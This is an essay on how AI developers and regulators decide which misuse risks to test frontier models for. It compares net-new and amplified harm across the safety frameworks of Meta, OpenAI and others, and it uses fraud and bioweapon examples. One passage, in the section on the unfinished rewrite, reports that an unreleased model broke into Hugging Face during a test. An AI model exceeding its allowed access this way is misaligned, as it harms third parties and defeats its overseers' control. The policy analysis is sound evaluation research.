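# Net-new harm and amplified harm in choosing which AI risks to test

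## Two ways AI can add to harm

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, test those models for abilities that could help someone do serious damage, as do government institutes and outside contractors. None of them can test for everything, so they concentrate on a few fields. One common rule is to favour fields where AI might make possible an attack that was out of reach before, over fields where AI makes a familiar crime cheaper or more frequent. Two invented cases show the difference.

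A fraud ring uses spear phishing, sending each target a message that draws on facts about them and seems to come from a friend or colleague. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described the labour involved in choosing worthwhile targets, studying their social and professional circles and writing a convincing message. The ring now gives the research and drafting to a language model and sends ten times as many messages. Losses rise, though perhaps not tenfold, since the ring had presumably picked its best prospects first. The crime is the same, but the banks and mail filters that already dealt with it now have more of it to handle.

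In the other case, a handful of people with basic laboratory training set out to make a known biological weapon. On their own, they would have given up when the work went wrong and none of them could tell why. With a model that answers like an experienced colleague, they get past that point and finish. The model lets more people make a weapon that already exists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for, includes a threshold that closely matches this case. A model meets it by giving "novice" actors real help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

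### The working vocabulary

Evaluators group possible harms into risk domains, such as biological weapons, and test each domain as a unit. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's survey of practice, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyber threats and some kinds of autonomous behaviour, but not fraud.

Within a domain, a threat model describes who would cause the harm, the steps they would take and the result. In a rough version for the novices, a small non-state group with basic training gets materials, works through a known method with an AI model's help, releases the agent and kills many people. A developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of AI ability at which it has promised to have safeguards ready.

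A capability evaluation tests what a model can do and, in this setting, whether it has reached the threshold. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea to release, and include how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best supporting software they have, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. OpenAI still treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since someone may later find a technique that draws out more of them.

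A high score does not show that the model adds anything, because a good textbook might have served as well. Evaluators therefore set a baseline, the tools and resources they assume the attacker already has. For its novice threshold, OpenAI assumes unlimited access to the tools of 2021, which predate today's chatbots. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from attackers who use little or no AI. The choice of baseline matters because each new release may add only a little compared with last year's models, but those small additions accumulate when measured against 2021.

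Counterfactual uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with an AI system and what the same attacker would achieve without it. If the fraud ring used to send 200 messages a week and now sends 2,000, its uplift is 1,800 messages a week. This figure doesn't measure how many people pay. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* separately estimates the number of attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the attacker's ability to reach richer and better-defended victims.

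Uplift can also be hard to define. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer whose thresholds depend on "material uplift". The developer would measure this by comparing a group that has the model with a group that does not, but it never specifies how large a difference counts as material.

The definition specifies "the same attacker" because a model's uplift always depends on who is using it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures each actor on a ladder with some rungs already built. AI adds a few more, and some remain missing. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but it doesn't supply centrifuges, and that gap matters far more to a hobbyist than to a state programme that already owns them.

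The selection rule depends on two terms. A net-new harm, like the novices' weapon, is a harmful outcome that nobody could bring about, as described, with the tools available before frontier AI. An amplified harm, like the ring's fraud, already occurs, but AI makes it cheaper, faster, more frequent or more effective.

Whether an outcome counts as new depends on how specifically it is described. States have made biological weapons before, so "a biological weapon" is not a new outcome, but "a biological weapon made by five people with a year of college biology" may well be. Adding detail can make fraud count as new too, since "two thousand individually researched letters a week from a ring of five" was probably out of reach before AI.

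### The division of 2018

Brundage and colleagues drew a similar distinction well before developers wrote it into their frameworks, in a report that grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford. They considered technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They predicted that, without adequate defences, existing threats would expand, new threats would appear, and the typical character of threats would change.

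The argument for expansion starts from two ordinary properties of software, efficiency and scalability. An AI system is efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could. It is scalable if more computing power, or more copies, gets more of the task done. Efficient systems allow attacks by people who could not have afforded them before. Scalable systems let those who could already afford an attack strike more often, and at some point it becomes worthwhile to attack targets that were never worth the effort. Brundage and colleagues added that AI might make more people willing to attack by sparing them the sight of their victims and the fear of being traced. Even military drone operators, who watch their targets through a camera, frequently develop post-traumatic stress.

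New threats have two origins in the report. Some tasks are beyond any human: most people cannot imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, and no team could steer every drone in a large swarm. Others arise because defenders use AI as well, and their systems have weaknesses that people do not share. A few altered pixels in the image of a stop sign can mislead a self-driving car and would not fool its passenger. (Newness wears off, of course. Voice cloning is a consumer product now, and a swindler who uses it in 2026 is hardly breaking new ground.)

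In the third class, Brundage and colleagues expected attacks to become especially effective, finely targeted, difficult to attribute and likely to exploit the weaknesses of AI systems. This class mostly describes what the first two kinds of threat look like once they are common, since nearly all of it follows from premises already used for those two. Brundage and colleagues derived fine targeting from efficiency and scalability, which also explain the expansion of existing threats. They derived difficult attribution from anonymity, which they had already used to explain why more people would be willing to attack. Attacks on AI systems come directly from the second class. Effectiveness follows partly from efficiency and scalability and partly from the capacity to exceed human performance, which was their first source of new threats.

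Phishing can be hard to classify as either net-new or amplified harm. Attackers have usually had to choose between many crude messages, which are profitable because of their volume despite a tiny success rate, and a few tailored ones, which work better but are too expensive to send en masse. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to ease that trade-off. If it eases far enough, everybody will receive tailored messages. They called mass spear phishing "currently infeasible" but classed it as an expansion of existing threats. It looks like growth in an old crime if you count messages, but the campaign as a whole is an operation that nobody could have run before.

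The novices' weapon, the standard example, is also hard to classify, because two serious attempts at the same distinction put it in different classes. In the 2018 scheme it belongs under expansion, because a wider set of actors carries out a known attack. OpenAI's 2025 criterion counts a change of actor as new, so the weapon is a net-new harm. Anyone who wants to put new threats first therefore has to specify in what respect a threat must be new.

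### Why evaluators have to choose

The distinction between net-new and amplified harm matters mainly because testing is expensive. If evaluators could easily afford to test for both fraud and weapons, they could argue about the labels afterwards. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) put the cost of thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities at millions a year. It also pointed out that waiting has a downside, because the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, so an ability that is expensive to bring out today will soon be within reach of many users.

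Testers are also short of time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they had days with a new model where they used to have weeks, and researchers often had to share a single rate-limited connection with other testers. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, received a request for a harder cyber test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, buying twenty flaws for a test would cost one to two million dollars, not including the cost of running models on it.

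Testing in some domains also requires security clearance. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. OpenAI holds that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, and in 2025 it moved the subject from the domains it tracks to a list for further research. Anthropic instead worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* argues that a private company would struggle to evaluate these risks alone. Outsiders learn little from such tests. When the agency tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The partnership did produce a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations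 from harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

Public funders face the same choice, and their budgets make it visible. The European Union's AI Office planned a €9,080,000 tender for outside help in assessing general-purpose models, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported, and divided it into six lots. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists €2 million for cyber offence, €1.8 million each for CBRN and loss of control, and €1.2 million each for harmful manipulation and broader sociotechnical risks. Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, each of these five lots pays for a risk model, scenarios, thresholds and new evaluation tools, so a field without a lot gets none of these from this tender.

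OpenAI is the clearest example of what a field loses when a company excludes it from its safety framework. The company measures its tracked domains at every major release and must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that crosses a threshold. In cybersecurity, one of those domains, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the highest threshold, which triggered stronger safeguards. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion was therefore excluded because of severity, and the requirement that a harm be net new is only one of several criteria.

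OpenAI kept its usage rules against persuasion harms and its investigations of influence operations, and it argued that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society. But persuasion has no threshold that would stop a release. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, has graded risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control but still none for harmful manipulation, which the company prefers to handle mainly by monitoring after release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objected to the whole approach because it covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. The details may change again, because OpenAI was rewriting the 2025 framework by August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules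 after the Hugging Face breach*.

Tests for the fraud ring and tests for the novices therefore compete for the same money and experts. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), in its account of which risks suit these frameworks, begins with marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds beyond what existing technology already poses. The ring's extra frauds also count as added risk, so this criterion doesn't settle which to test. Those frauds are close to certain and countable. The novices may never finish their weapon, with or without a model, but if they do, thousands could die. The question is whether a possible new harm should take priority over an increase in a common one.

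## What "net new" means in developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI requires a risk to be "net new" before it sets thresholds and safeguards for it, an idea it took from Meta (2025). An old crime can count as net new if AI makes it large enough or cheap enough, so the rule could cover the ring's fraud as well as the novices' weapon, even though a quick reading would exclude the fraud. Meta has had scams on its list of catastrophic outcomes from the start.

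### The clause and its history

The net-new criterion first appeared in Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. Meta began with outcomes it wanted to prevent and worked back to the events that might cause them. An outcome had to meet four conditions to be included. There had to be a plausible path to it, with at least one scenario that testers could simulate. It had to be catastrophic and net new, and the damage had to be either immediate or irreparable.

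Two months later OpenAI adopted a very similar list and credited Meta in a footnote. It made testability a separate criterion, "measurable", and defined severity with figures. Its previous framework had no criterion for novelty. There, OpenAI (2023) described its categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and promised to keep looking for dangers it had missed.

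Meta revised its document in April 2026 and renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The revision keeps the four tests but changes the net-new clause, which now exists in three versions.

| | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | "Large scale, devastating", no figure | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Large scale, devastating", no figure |
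| How an outcome may be new | "i.e." scale, actor, cost | "including" scale, actor, cost | "e.g." scale, actor, cost |
| Tools in the baseline | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools, for example those of 2021, without frontier AI | Existing tools, without general-purpose AI |

To apply any of these, an evaluator writes down an outcome, its scale, the people who cause it and how much they spend. The evaluator then considers whether those people could cause it at that scale, for that money, with only the baseline tools. If they could not, the outcome is net new.

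### Scale, actor and cost

An outcome can be written as (h, s, a, c), where h is the kind of harm, s its scale, a the people who cause it and c what they spend. If F is the set of all such combinations that people can achieve with the baseline tools, an outcome is net new when it lies outside F. The kind of harm can be an old one, such as theft, as long as the full combination is outside F. The plausibility test also requires a believable path by which AI would make the outcome achievable.

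Suppose the ring of five currently steals $200,000 a year and spends $50,000 doing it. If AI let the same five people steal $2 million for the same $50,000, that would probably be net new, since they could not have done it before. It would also be net new if AI let them steal the original $200,000 for $500, even though their victims would lose no more than they do now. Every familiar harm has some version outside F, because nobody can do anything on an unlimited scale for free.

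The severity test accounts for many of the exclusions. If each ring stole $2 million, it would take 100,000 such rings to steal $200 billion, roughly where OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins. OpenAI does not specify whether evaluators should add up separate crimes in this way, but some of its thresholds refer to the frequency and total volume of attacks, which suggests that evaluators may.

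The net-new clause does exclude a model that only helps people mount an attack they could already mount without it, at the same scale and price. The Frontier Model Forum's marginal risk criterion is much the same, since it leaves out a model that is merely "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

The definitions in the table also differ in whether they list every criterion. Meta's 2025 version introduces scale, actor and cost with "i.e.", which makes the list complete. But one of Meta's scenarios from that year has a model breaking into a well-defended company either cheaply or "in short amount of time", and time is not on the list. OpenAI's "including" and Meta's later "e.g." leave the list open, so an attack could presumably qualify because it is faster or harder to trace.

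None of the three versions specifies how detailed the description should be or how far an outcome must lie beyond F. Meta acknowledged in 2025 that evaluation science could not yet provide definitive numbers for uplift, and it left the final judgement to senior decision-makers advised by experts. This is reasonable for a young science, but two careful people could apply the same clause to the same scam and disagree.

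### Which tools count as already existing

The first version of Meta's framework set no cutoff date for "existing tools and resources" and did not exclude AI from them. Its glossary suggested that AI was included, since it described an uplift study as a comparison with a control group that has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". On that reading, the baseline rises with every release, by Meta or anyone else, and small gains from successive models are never counted together.

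The 2026 version fixes this for the choice of domains, where Meta now assumes an attacker without general-purpose AI. But in the glossary's description of an uplift study, the control group still has existing AI models. The document therefore uses two baselines. Meta can include a domain because AI as a whole makes some outcome possible, then test a particular model and find that it adds little to the models already on the market. Both findings can be true, but anyone reading a low uplift figure needs to know which baseline the study used.

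OpenAI's "net new" clause gives 2021 only as an example of a cut-off date, and the novice threshold is the only threshold that sets 2021 as the date. OpenAI measures AI self-improvement, the ability of AI to speed up AI research, from 2024, and its cyber thresholds have no date. A separate clause on marginal risk covers dangerous models released by OpenAI's rivals.

Comparing against a fixed date can overstate AI's effect. Attackers have gained other tools since 2021, and a comparison with that year includes the effects of all of them unless the tester corrects for this. For example, a specialised protein-design program from 2024 is not general-purpose AI, so it belongs in Meta's present baseline, but it would fall outside OpenAI's if the tester took 2021 literally. A novice who succeeded with the program and a chatbot together would then show more uplift under OpenAI's rule than under Meta's,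 even though the chatbot was the same.

### High and Critical

OpenAI uses the distinction between old and new harms again when it sets thresholds within each domain. A capability is High if it significantly increases "existing risk vectors for severe harm" (a vector is roughly a kind of attack), and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent.

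A domain has to be net new to be included, but its High threshold concerns existing kinds of attack. These requirements are consistent because, under the parenthetical about scale, actor and cost, a known weapon in the hands of novices still counts as net new. OpenAI describes the danger at this level as a higher "likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks with known agents. Anyone who read that description without the "net new" label would take it for an amplified harm.

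The High threshold for cybersecurity is more explicit. A model reaches it by removing the bottlenecks that keep cyber operations small. It could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. OpenAI worries about growth in "the volume of existing cyberattacks", which could upset the balance between attackers and defenders even if nobody invents a new attack.

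The Critical level for cyber does require something new. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel strategy against a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI considers novel operations generally the most serious because they are unpredictable and scarce.

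OpenAI requires safeguards to be ready before release for a model at the High level, and also during development for one at Critical. In 2025 it committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI therefore still tests a model that only increases the number of familiar cyberattacks, and can still delay its release, but it requires safeguards earlier if the model creates a new kind of threat.

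In 2023, OpenAI's High and Critical levels for biology each mixed new threats with known ones. High covered helping an expert create a new threat and helping someone with basic training make a known one. Critical covered helping an expert create a highly dangerous new agent and helping anyone make a known weapon. Under the 2025 revision, High covers helping novices make known weapons, and Critical is kept for highly dangerous new agents and full automation. Full automation counts as Critical even if the agent is known, so the new element there is that no person is needed.

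OpenAI had previously placed a weak new biological agent made by an expert at High, because it would be an early sign of worse agents, against which vaccines might be poor or missing. The 2025 wording seems to leave this case out. The agent is too new for High, which covers known threats, and too weak for Critical, which covers highly dangerous ones. The framework prioritizes new threats but has no explicit threshold for a mild one, even though it may be the best warning testers get.

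### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

Once a domain is on the list, the company has to decide how much a particular model contributes to the harm. Meta answered this differently in the two versions of its framework.

In 2025 a model reached Meta's Critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which Meta's glossary defined as one that "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two rival models had the same dangerous ability, neither would reach the level, since neither would be necessary while the other was available. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called the thresholds ambiguous and narrow, and objected that some of the safeguards would not apply to a model that helped with only one important step.

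The objection is fair for the Critical level, but it overstates the gap in Meta's framework. Meta also had a High level for models that gave significant uplift without enabling a whole scenario, and it would not release those until it had reduced the risk. Each scenario also covered only an essential part of the path to catastrophe, so a model did not have to supply the entire path to be Critical. Under the framework, Meta might well have been free to keep developing the model in the example, but it probably could not have released it without first reducing the risk.

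In 2026 Meta made "substantially contribute" the main standard, meaning that the model is a material factor in the outcome. A model is rated High if deploying it could contribute this much. It is now rated Critical if continuing to develop it could do so, or if deploying it could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. The older phrase "uniquely enable" remains at the Critical level, but without the sentence about this particular model.

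This trigger is easier to reach, and the consequences now sound milder. Meta changed the measure for Critical from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for High from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical change is smaller than the labels suggest, because the 2025 text already allowed work to resume once Meta had found adequate mitigations. The new text allows development at Critical to continue only while catastrophic risks stay within "acceptable levels". METR (2025), a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, compared developers' frameworks and noted that there was no consensus on what level is acceptable.

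The revision mostly improves the net-new criterion. An outcome still has to be out of reach without general-purpose AI, but a model no longer has to be the first to make it achievable. A company therefore cannot excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that another company built one earlier.

### Why scams are in Meta's framework

The first version of Meta's framework had three cyber outcomes. Two concerned break-ins and software flaws, and the third was widespread economic damage through "scaled long form fraud and scams". Its example was pig butchering, in which a swindler befriends someone over weeks or months and then draws them into a fake investment. Criminals already run this scheme, using people to talk to the victims.

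In Meta's scenario, a model by itself grooms the victims, adapts its accounts and servers to evade the platforms' defences, coordinates across several services and moves the money, for "significantly less than the cost of services on the black market". The lower cost makes the outcome net new. Someone with enough money can already hire a crew to do the same work, but not at that price.

Comparing the cost of a harm with black-market prices has some appeal, because investigators can sometimes find out what criminal services charge. If wages, accounts and laundering cost $2,000 per victim, a model that did everything for $200 would clearly qualify and one that did it for $1,900 presumably would not, but Meta doesn't say where between those figures "significantly less" begins. In 2026 Meta replaced the market price with whatever cost or time is feasible without frontier AI, which is much harder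 to look up.

The later version also gives more weight to volume. Meta describes a model that gets tens of thousands of realistic accounts past verification systems, and one that launders money at a rate "previously impossible due to manual bottlenecks". The crimes are the same, but they no longer need the many people they once did. A fraud ring that uses AI only to write its letters, like the one described earlier, falls well short of this because its members still have to open the accounts, answer the replies and move the money.

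Meta is less specific about how it will test for scams than for break-ins. The first test for break-ins has a numerical threshold. A model stays at the lowest risk level if it solves fewer than three-quarters of the simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten tries at each. For scams, Meta promises to study how scammers work now, find the largest bottlenecks that AI might remove and build an evaluation for each, but the framework doesn't yet set a pass mark for those evaluations.

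Scams may also not pass Meta's other tests, which require damage to be immediate or beyond remedy. Losses from a long con accumulate over months and across many victims, and banks can sometimes stop or recover a payment. Arguably, each victim feels the loss at once and seldom gets the money back. Meta doesn't make that argument, though it does send other gradual or partly reparable harms to separate safety processes. It may matter that Meta sees more of the problem than most developers do, because it owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where scammers look for victims.

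### How OpenAI came to drop persuasion

Scams once fit into OpenAI's framework too, under persuasion, which the 2023 version tracked alongside cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast. A model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost, so OpenAI graded models by the quality of human persuasion they could match.

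At the Low level, a model persuaded about as well as a poor article. At Medium, it matched ordinary human writing or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. OpenAI compared this effect to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" and named scammers and spear phishers among those likely to benefit. A model at High could rival a "country-wide change agent" and dramatically affect elections, while one at Critical could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. If a model still scored High after mitigations, OpenAI could not deploy it.

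The levels below Critical covered persuasion that people can already do and that AI would make cheaper, while Critical covered persuasion beyond human ability. The old category therefore included both amplified and net-new harm, with a fairly clear border between them.

When OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025, it wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". This might refer to all five criteria, but OpenAI mentioned only severity in its explanation. A lack of novelty would have been a weak reason to remove the category, because nobody could previously have had a large workforce of persuaders at almost no cost, and persuasion at the Critical level would be new by any standard.

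The severity argument works well against the lower levels. A manipulated election could do lasting harm to a country without killing thousands of people or causing a quantifiable loss of hundreds of billions of dollars. The argument works less well against Critical. A model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest could presumably get a great many people killed, and in 2023 OpenAI had called that ability "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". The company may have come to think it too remote, or the route from persuasion to mass death too indirect to model, but it gave neither explanation.

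Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to judge a domain by its most likely harms or by its worst. OpenAI keeps biology in the framework because of attacks that have not happened. By the same reasoning, it could have kept a Critical threshold for persuasion and dropped the other persuasion thresholds.

As examples of the wider social remedies it preferred, OpenAI cited its work with C2PA, which develops standards for recording where media came from, and its support for state bills on the subject in Florida and California. Such records can expose a faked video but do little for someone in a long conversation with a persuasive chatbot. The 2023 levels covered this kind of interactive persuasion as well as fixed content.

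Parts of the persuasion category remain elsewhere in the framework. In 2023 it included tests of deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. OpenAI now mentions social engineering under long-range autonomy, and deception under undermining safeguards. Both are research categories, where the company studies a danger without setting thresholds that would hold back a release. They mainly concern models that act on their own. OpenAI now relies on its usage rules and investigators to deal with people who use a persuasive model to swindle others.

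The removal was one of Mowshowitz's objections to the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 partly restores the category by covering harmful manipulation, as the law now requires.

In the spring of 2025, Meta and OpenAI had almost the same net-new clause but treated scams in opposite ways. Meta described scams by their cost and listed them as a catastrophe, while OpenAI removed the only category whose levels mentioned them. How each company defined severe harm explains more of this difference than the net-new clause does.

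### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the European Union

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has no separate novelty test. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For CBRN and cyber offence, the Code counts both lower barriers to entry and greater impact, so a developer cannot dismiss a risk just because the attack is not new. The closest thing to a novelty test is the Act's definition of a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

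The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tied its misuse thresholds to additional expected harm at a severe scale. An increase in an existing harm can meet that standard as easily as a new harm can. The same version also added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, had thresholds for CBRN weapons that depended on who received the help, with the lower one covering people with basic technical training and the higher one covering moderately resourced state programmes. The policy didn't use the phrase "net new", but its thresholds correspond to newness by actor, one of OpenAI's three respects in which a harm can be new.

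### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's criterion may change, because the company announced on 18 August 2026 that it is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin attributed that decision to Astra coming close to the Critical threshold for cyber and to an unreleased OpenAI model that, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin dated most of the framework to December 2023, but OpenAI added the net-new test, along with some other parts, in 2025.

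That test is hard to apply to the break-in. The phrase "by that threat actor" implies a person or group who wants to do harm and whose abilities the evaluator can compare with and without AI. When a model attacks a company during its own evaluation, there is no such person or group, so the evaluator has no baseline for the comparison.

OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it rated Astra against it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, offered guidelines for documenting that a training run is safe enough to continue, and OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes its safeguards from training to release. A rewritten *Preparedness Framework* does not seem to have been published by then, which leaves the five tests of April 2025 as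 the latest published version and the future of the net-new clause undecided.

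## Arguments for and against putting net-new harm first

Meta and OpenAI both require a harm to be net new, but neither explains at length why newness should matter. Readers have to piece together the argument from remarks elsewhere in the two companies' frameworks and from the Frontier Model Forum, to which both belong. Critics respond that AI is already hurting people in familiar ways, and that nobody has shown the new harms to be larger.

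### How much of the harm the developer causes

If a developer is responsible mainly for harms that would not happen without its product, it should look for net-new harms first. These harms could not happen without frontier AI, while most of a common harm would happen anyway. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) comes close to this argument from causal responsibility, since it reserves safety frameworks for models that add risk and do not merely replace a search engine. Meta's older standard, "uniquely enable", was stricter.

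The argument compares the wrong quantities. Most of the ring's fraud would have happened without AI, but the extra 1,800 letters a week would not have, so they depend on a model as completely as the novices' weapon does. The weapon also has other causes, such as whoever sold the novices their materials. Meta itself says the path to a catastrophe is often extremely complex and involves many elements besides the model.

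No single company is a necessary cause either if its rivals sell models that are just as useful to the novices, which is the same problem that "uniquely enable" had.

The remaining argument for putting net-new harm first is that it is easier to prove. Investigators who found a chatbot's instructions in the novices' laboratory could trace the attack to a particular model, but nobody can tell which of the ring's victims would have kept their money without the chatbot. A company therefore has legal and reputational reasons to worry more about the weapon, even though the victims' losses are just as large when nobody can identify them.

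### What a developer's safeguards can stop

A developer can refuse requests, monitor use, ban accounts and limit who gets access. These measures prevent a harm only if the attacker cannot get the same help elsewhere. Someone who needs a frontier model to make a weapon has no substitute for it, while a scammer refused by one chatbot can try another, copy an old template or hire a writer. On this view, called the leverage argument below, a test followed by a safeguard prevents more harm in a net-new domain than in an amplified one.

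This is the best argument for the criterion, but the advantage may not last. OpenAI acknowledges that a rival could release an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, which would limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI could then relax them, provided it announced the change, did not meaningfully increase overall risk and stayed more protective than the rival. Mowshowitz thought companies could easily use such a clause as an excuse. The Frontier Model Forum uses "risk creep" to mean the gradual escalation that can follow when developers measure themselves against a moving baseline.

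Substitutes also help the fraud ring less than they seem to. If the main AI services all shut its members out, they can go back to writing by hand, but only at 200 letters a week. The safeguards would then remove the whole increase that came from AI, even though the ring stays in business.

How much a company needs to test for a harm before release depends largely on whether the harm gives warning. A company that serves its model over the internet can withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, so it can test less beforehand for harms that build up slowly. Fraud is a likely example. The blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, applied this reasoning to biological and cyber misuse, expecting that people would probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse occurred. The Frontier Model Forum, however, holds that extreme harms typically lack adequate warning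 signs. If ailabwatch is right, testing before release is less valuable for weapons too. But relying on early warning would be unwise for a contagious agent, since one small release of the agent could be enough to cause large-scale harm.

### Harms that nobody else is preparing for

The argument from neglect is that extra effort does the most good where few others are working. Banks and police already work on fraud because its victims complain, but a harm that has never happened has no victims, so a developer that can see it coming may be the only one preparing for it. Relatedly, OpenAI says in a footnote that it learns about existing risks from past deployments, but that net-new risks may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

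*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives a similar reason for concentrating on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI. It argues that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, could cover broader concerns. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition covered, but it keeps scams, so its scope does not directly support choosing risks by whether the harm is net-new.

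The argument for putting net-new harm first rests on a weak premise, that common harms get enough attention. Work on deepfakes, synthetic media that imitate real people, suggests that researchers can badly neglect a familiar harm. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) classifies 438 papers on deepfake detection published between 2017 and 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 276 (71%) concerned video of public figures and 111 concerned cloned voices, nearly all in recordings rather than live phone calls. Only one was mainly about intimate images that people make of classmates or acquaintances.

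The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child sexual abuse material, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In 2024, deepfakes spread through more than 500 South Korean schools and had thousands of victims. Raza looked at that year's elections in several large democracies and found no documented case where a fake video decided the result.

Raza's search terms picked up little from security conferences, where researchers may study the same abuse under other names, and the foundation's figures cover only what it assessed. Even so, a gap in the search would not easily explain a ratio of 276 papers to one.

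### The pull of an imagined catastrophe

Raza's findings also support the objection that evaluators who give priority to unprecedented harms will tend to favour the most vivid stories over documented harms. An evaluator can check an account of a common harm against police records and victim surveys, but there are no records of an unprecedented one.

Raza describes how this happened with deepfakes. A fake video of a head of state gets international coverage and prompts hearings and calls for research, while abuse among schoolchildren mostly appears in periodic statistics. Researchers then build on existing datasets because reviewers know them and can compare results. Ten of the 13 widely cited benchmarks concern public figures. Face-swap data is plentiful, but the subjects with the most victims are the hardest to study because researchers cannot legally collect child abuse images or easily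 obtain recordings of scam calls.

The other criteria in the frameworks are meant to guard against this. OpenAI requires a plausible causal path to the harm and a test that closely tracks it, so its evaluators must break a feared scenario into steps they can examine. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns developers against "becoming overly speculative", while admitting that developers have little evidence to go on. Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint, that OpenAI's framework covers only named, measurable dangers. He wanted OpenAI to keep its former category for unknown dangers. ailabwatch was glad to see it go, arguing that the category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

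These safeguards do more to limit speculation about how an attack would work than about how likely it is. A laboratory test can show that a model gives sound advice on a difficult step, but not how many people want to take that step.

The deepfake case is also weaker evidence against prioritizing novelty than it first appears. Before AI, scammers could not easily imitate a grandchild's voice over the phone either, so both the threat researchers prepared for and the fraud that occurred could have passed a net-new test. People have also used AI to impersonate public figures, but with different aims from the ones researchers expected. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns that use AI-generated voices of senior US officials to gain access to people's accounts, information or money. Researchers seem to have wrongly assumed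 that the most prominent targets were the most likely ones. A net-new test would not have corrected that mistake, though it may not have caused it.

### A clause that can give either answer

Some critics would object that the criterion doesn't determine which domain to test. The clause on scale, actor and cost leaves open how much detail to use in describing a harm, so an evaluator can pick a domain first and then describe its harm in a way that meets the criterion.

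A company could fix much of this by writing down the attacker, scale and budget before testing, and by stating how large a change counts as net-new, such as a tenfold fall in cost. That would make the classification consistent, though someone would still have to justify the threshold.

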